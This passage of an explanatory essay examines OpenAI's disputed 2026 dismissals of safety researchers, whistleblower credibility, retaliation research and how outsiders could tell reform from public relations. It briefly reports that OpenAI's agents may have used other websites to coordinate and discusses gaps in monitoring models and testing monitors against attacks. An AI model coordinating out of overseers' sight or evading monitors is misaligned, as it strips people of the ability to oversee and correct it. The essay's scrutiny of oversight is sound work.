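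OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule each person broke. Employers often withhold such details to protect privacy or avoid a lawsuit, but OpenAI could still give its reasons to the researchers themselves. Balesni publicly invited it to do so in writing, and predicted that it would not because he considered the stated grounds a pretext.

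On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two other OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

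The same day, OpenAI announced that its new monitoring system had flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours in advance when run on a replay. The result is encouraging, but it also suggests that the two employees were right to ask for better monitoring.

### What dismissal does to an insider's testimony

Two of the three dismissed researchers had helped investigate OpenAI's worst known safety incident. This looks suspicious, but it fits both OpenAI's account and the researchers', because people whose job is to share information with outsiders also have the most chances to break the rules about sharing it. Wang's alleged offence involved an executive's inbox, which slightly supports OpenAI's claim that the problem went beyond contact with evaluators, though it does not show that she did anything wrong.

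OpenAI has dismissed safety staff in disputed circumstances before. In 2024 it dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said that before his dismissal OpenAI had questioned him about his team's "loyalty" and what he did during the board crisis, as Zvi recounts. The safety executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had warned that a planned "adult mode" would harm ChatGPT users and that safeguards against child exploitation were too weak, according to Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026). OpenAI gave a different reason each time, and the employees disputed it. Several disputed dismissals are more worrying than one, but people dismissed for good reason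 often dispute it too.

A dismissal shows that speaking up or working with outsiders can put an employee's job at risk, but it is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation. Kokotajlo chose to risk his equity, whereas Korbak, Wang and Balesni did not choose to lose their jobs and may not have expected to. Once OpenAI had dismissed them, they also had less to lose by criticising it.

Dismissal also gives an insider a grievance, and it lets the company answer anything they say later with a charge of misconduct. Timnit Gebru's departure from Google led to a similar argument about whether she had resigned and how she had behaved, which drew attention away from her paper. In October 2026 the press mostly covered why OpenAI had dismissed the researchers rather than whether people could still monitor its models, a main subject of their letter.

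Emails from August in which Korbak or Balesni objected to something would be more convincing than their posts from October, just as Roger Boisjoly's memo was more convincing because he wrote it before the Challenger accident. The two employees who complained about monitoring are in the strongest position, because their reported warning came before both the Hugging Face attack and the dismissals.

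### Announcing the bad news first

Psychologists have tested whether people benefit from "stealing thunder", which means revealing damaging facts about themselves before an opponent does. In a 1993 study of mock trials, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle found that jurors were less likely to convict a defendant with previous convictions if his own lawyer was the first to mention them. In a 2005 study by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, participants rated a company as more credible if it announced a crisis itself, and those who found it more credible considered the crisis less severe.

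The advantage can disappear when people notice the tactic. In a 2003 experiment by Dolnik, Case and Williams, the tactic no longer helped once the opposing lawyer told jurors about it. Critics of the AI companies try something similar when they describe the companies' frank talk about AI's dangers as marketing.

Coxon spoke first, so Amodei did not steal Coxon's thunder. But Amodei's earlier warnings may have had a similar effect, because people who had already heard the head of Anthropic talk about catastrophe had less reason to be shocked when an employee did. In these experiments, though, the company or lawyer revealed the same facts that someone else would have. Amodei had conceded that AI was dangerous, which is different from conceding Coxon's charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

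A company that announces one incident can also gain undeserved trust about others. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, but in September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why it had not disclosed that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate. Researchers investigating the hijacking of a German website had suggested that OpenAI knew about that case by June. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

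### Whether retaliation silences other employees

Wang told OpenAI's remaining staff that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, "you could be next". OpenAI denies that this is why it dismissed her. But even if the dismissals were justified, employees can be afraid because they don't know what the three did wrong, and they will probably be more cautious than the rules require.

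Research on other workplaces gives mixed evidence on whether the threat of retaliation deters reporting. In a 2005 review, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran combined 26 samples of workers. People who expected retaliation were less likely to say they would report wrongdoing, but the threat had little connection with who had actually reported it. Threats may still deter reporting, because people who have already reported something may describe their workplace as threatening based on how they were treated afterwards, which could hide a deterrent effect.

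Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found better evidence of deterrence in 2021 by studying changes in American unemployment benefits. More generous benefits make losing a job less costly, whether or not a worker has a complaint. When states raised benefits, workers filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator. This suggests that fear of losing income keeps some people quiet.

AI researchers are richer than most of those workers and can find new jobs more easily, so unemployment may frighten them less. They may worry more about their equity, their reputation or an accusation of leaking secrets that follows them to another company. Legal protection does little for someone who talks informally with an outside researcher instead of making a report that the law recognises. The dismissals may therefore discourage such conversations more than they discourage formal complaints.

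If OpenAI's current staff sign the next open letter anonymously, as they did in 2024 but not in July 2026, that would suggest they have become more afraid, provided the letter is no more critical of the company than the last one.

### How to tell reform from public relations

It costs OpenAI nothing to agree with the researchers' recommendations, so the useful evidence is whether it carries them out.

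| What the company says | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is committed to outside evaluators | Whether METR keeps at least the access it had in August, and whether it can publish findings without OpenAI's approval |
| OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns | Whether it gives the three written reasons, and whether an independent investigator can see the evidence |
| OpenAI can now detect attacks like the one on Hugging Face much earlier | Whether an evaluator can repeat the replay and test the monitors on attacks they have not seen |
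| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees critical decisions | When the committee learned of the incidents, and whether the company rejected any of its recommendations |
| Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown | Which bills it supports, and what its lobbyists ask legislators to change |

Some of these checks depend on material that the companies control. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to Casar's August request for information, but he considered neither reply sufficient. He complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). Companies have a good reason not to publish all of their logs, which can contain security details that would help an attacker. But an evaluator could inspect them privately, as METR and Redwood did in August, and report what the company had left out of its own account.

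Changes to safety teams are easier to see, though it is harder to tell what they mean. OpenAI has split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. It also disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team and moved the members elsewhere (Platformer, *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). A reorganisation can spread safety work through a company or quietly end it. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know how many people still do the work, how much computing power they have and whether any of them can delay a launch.
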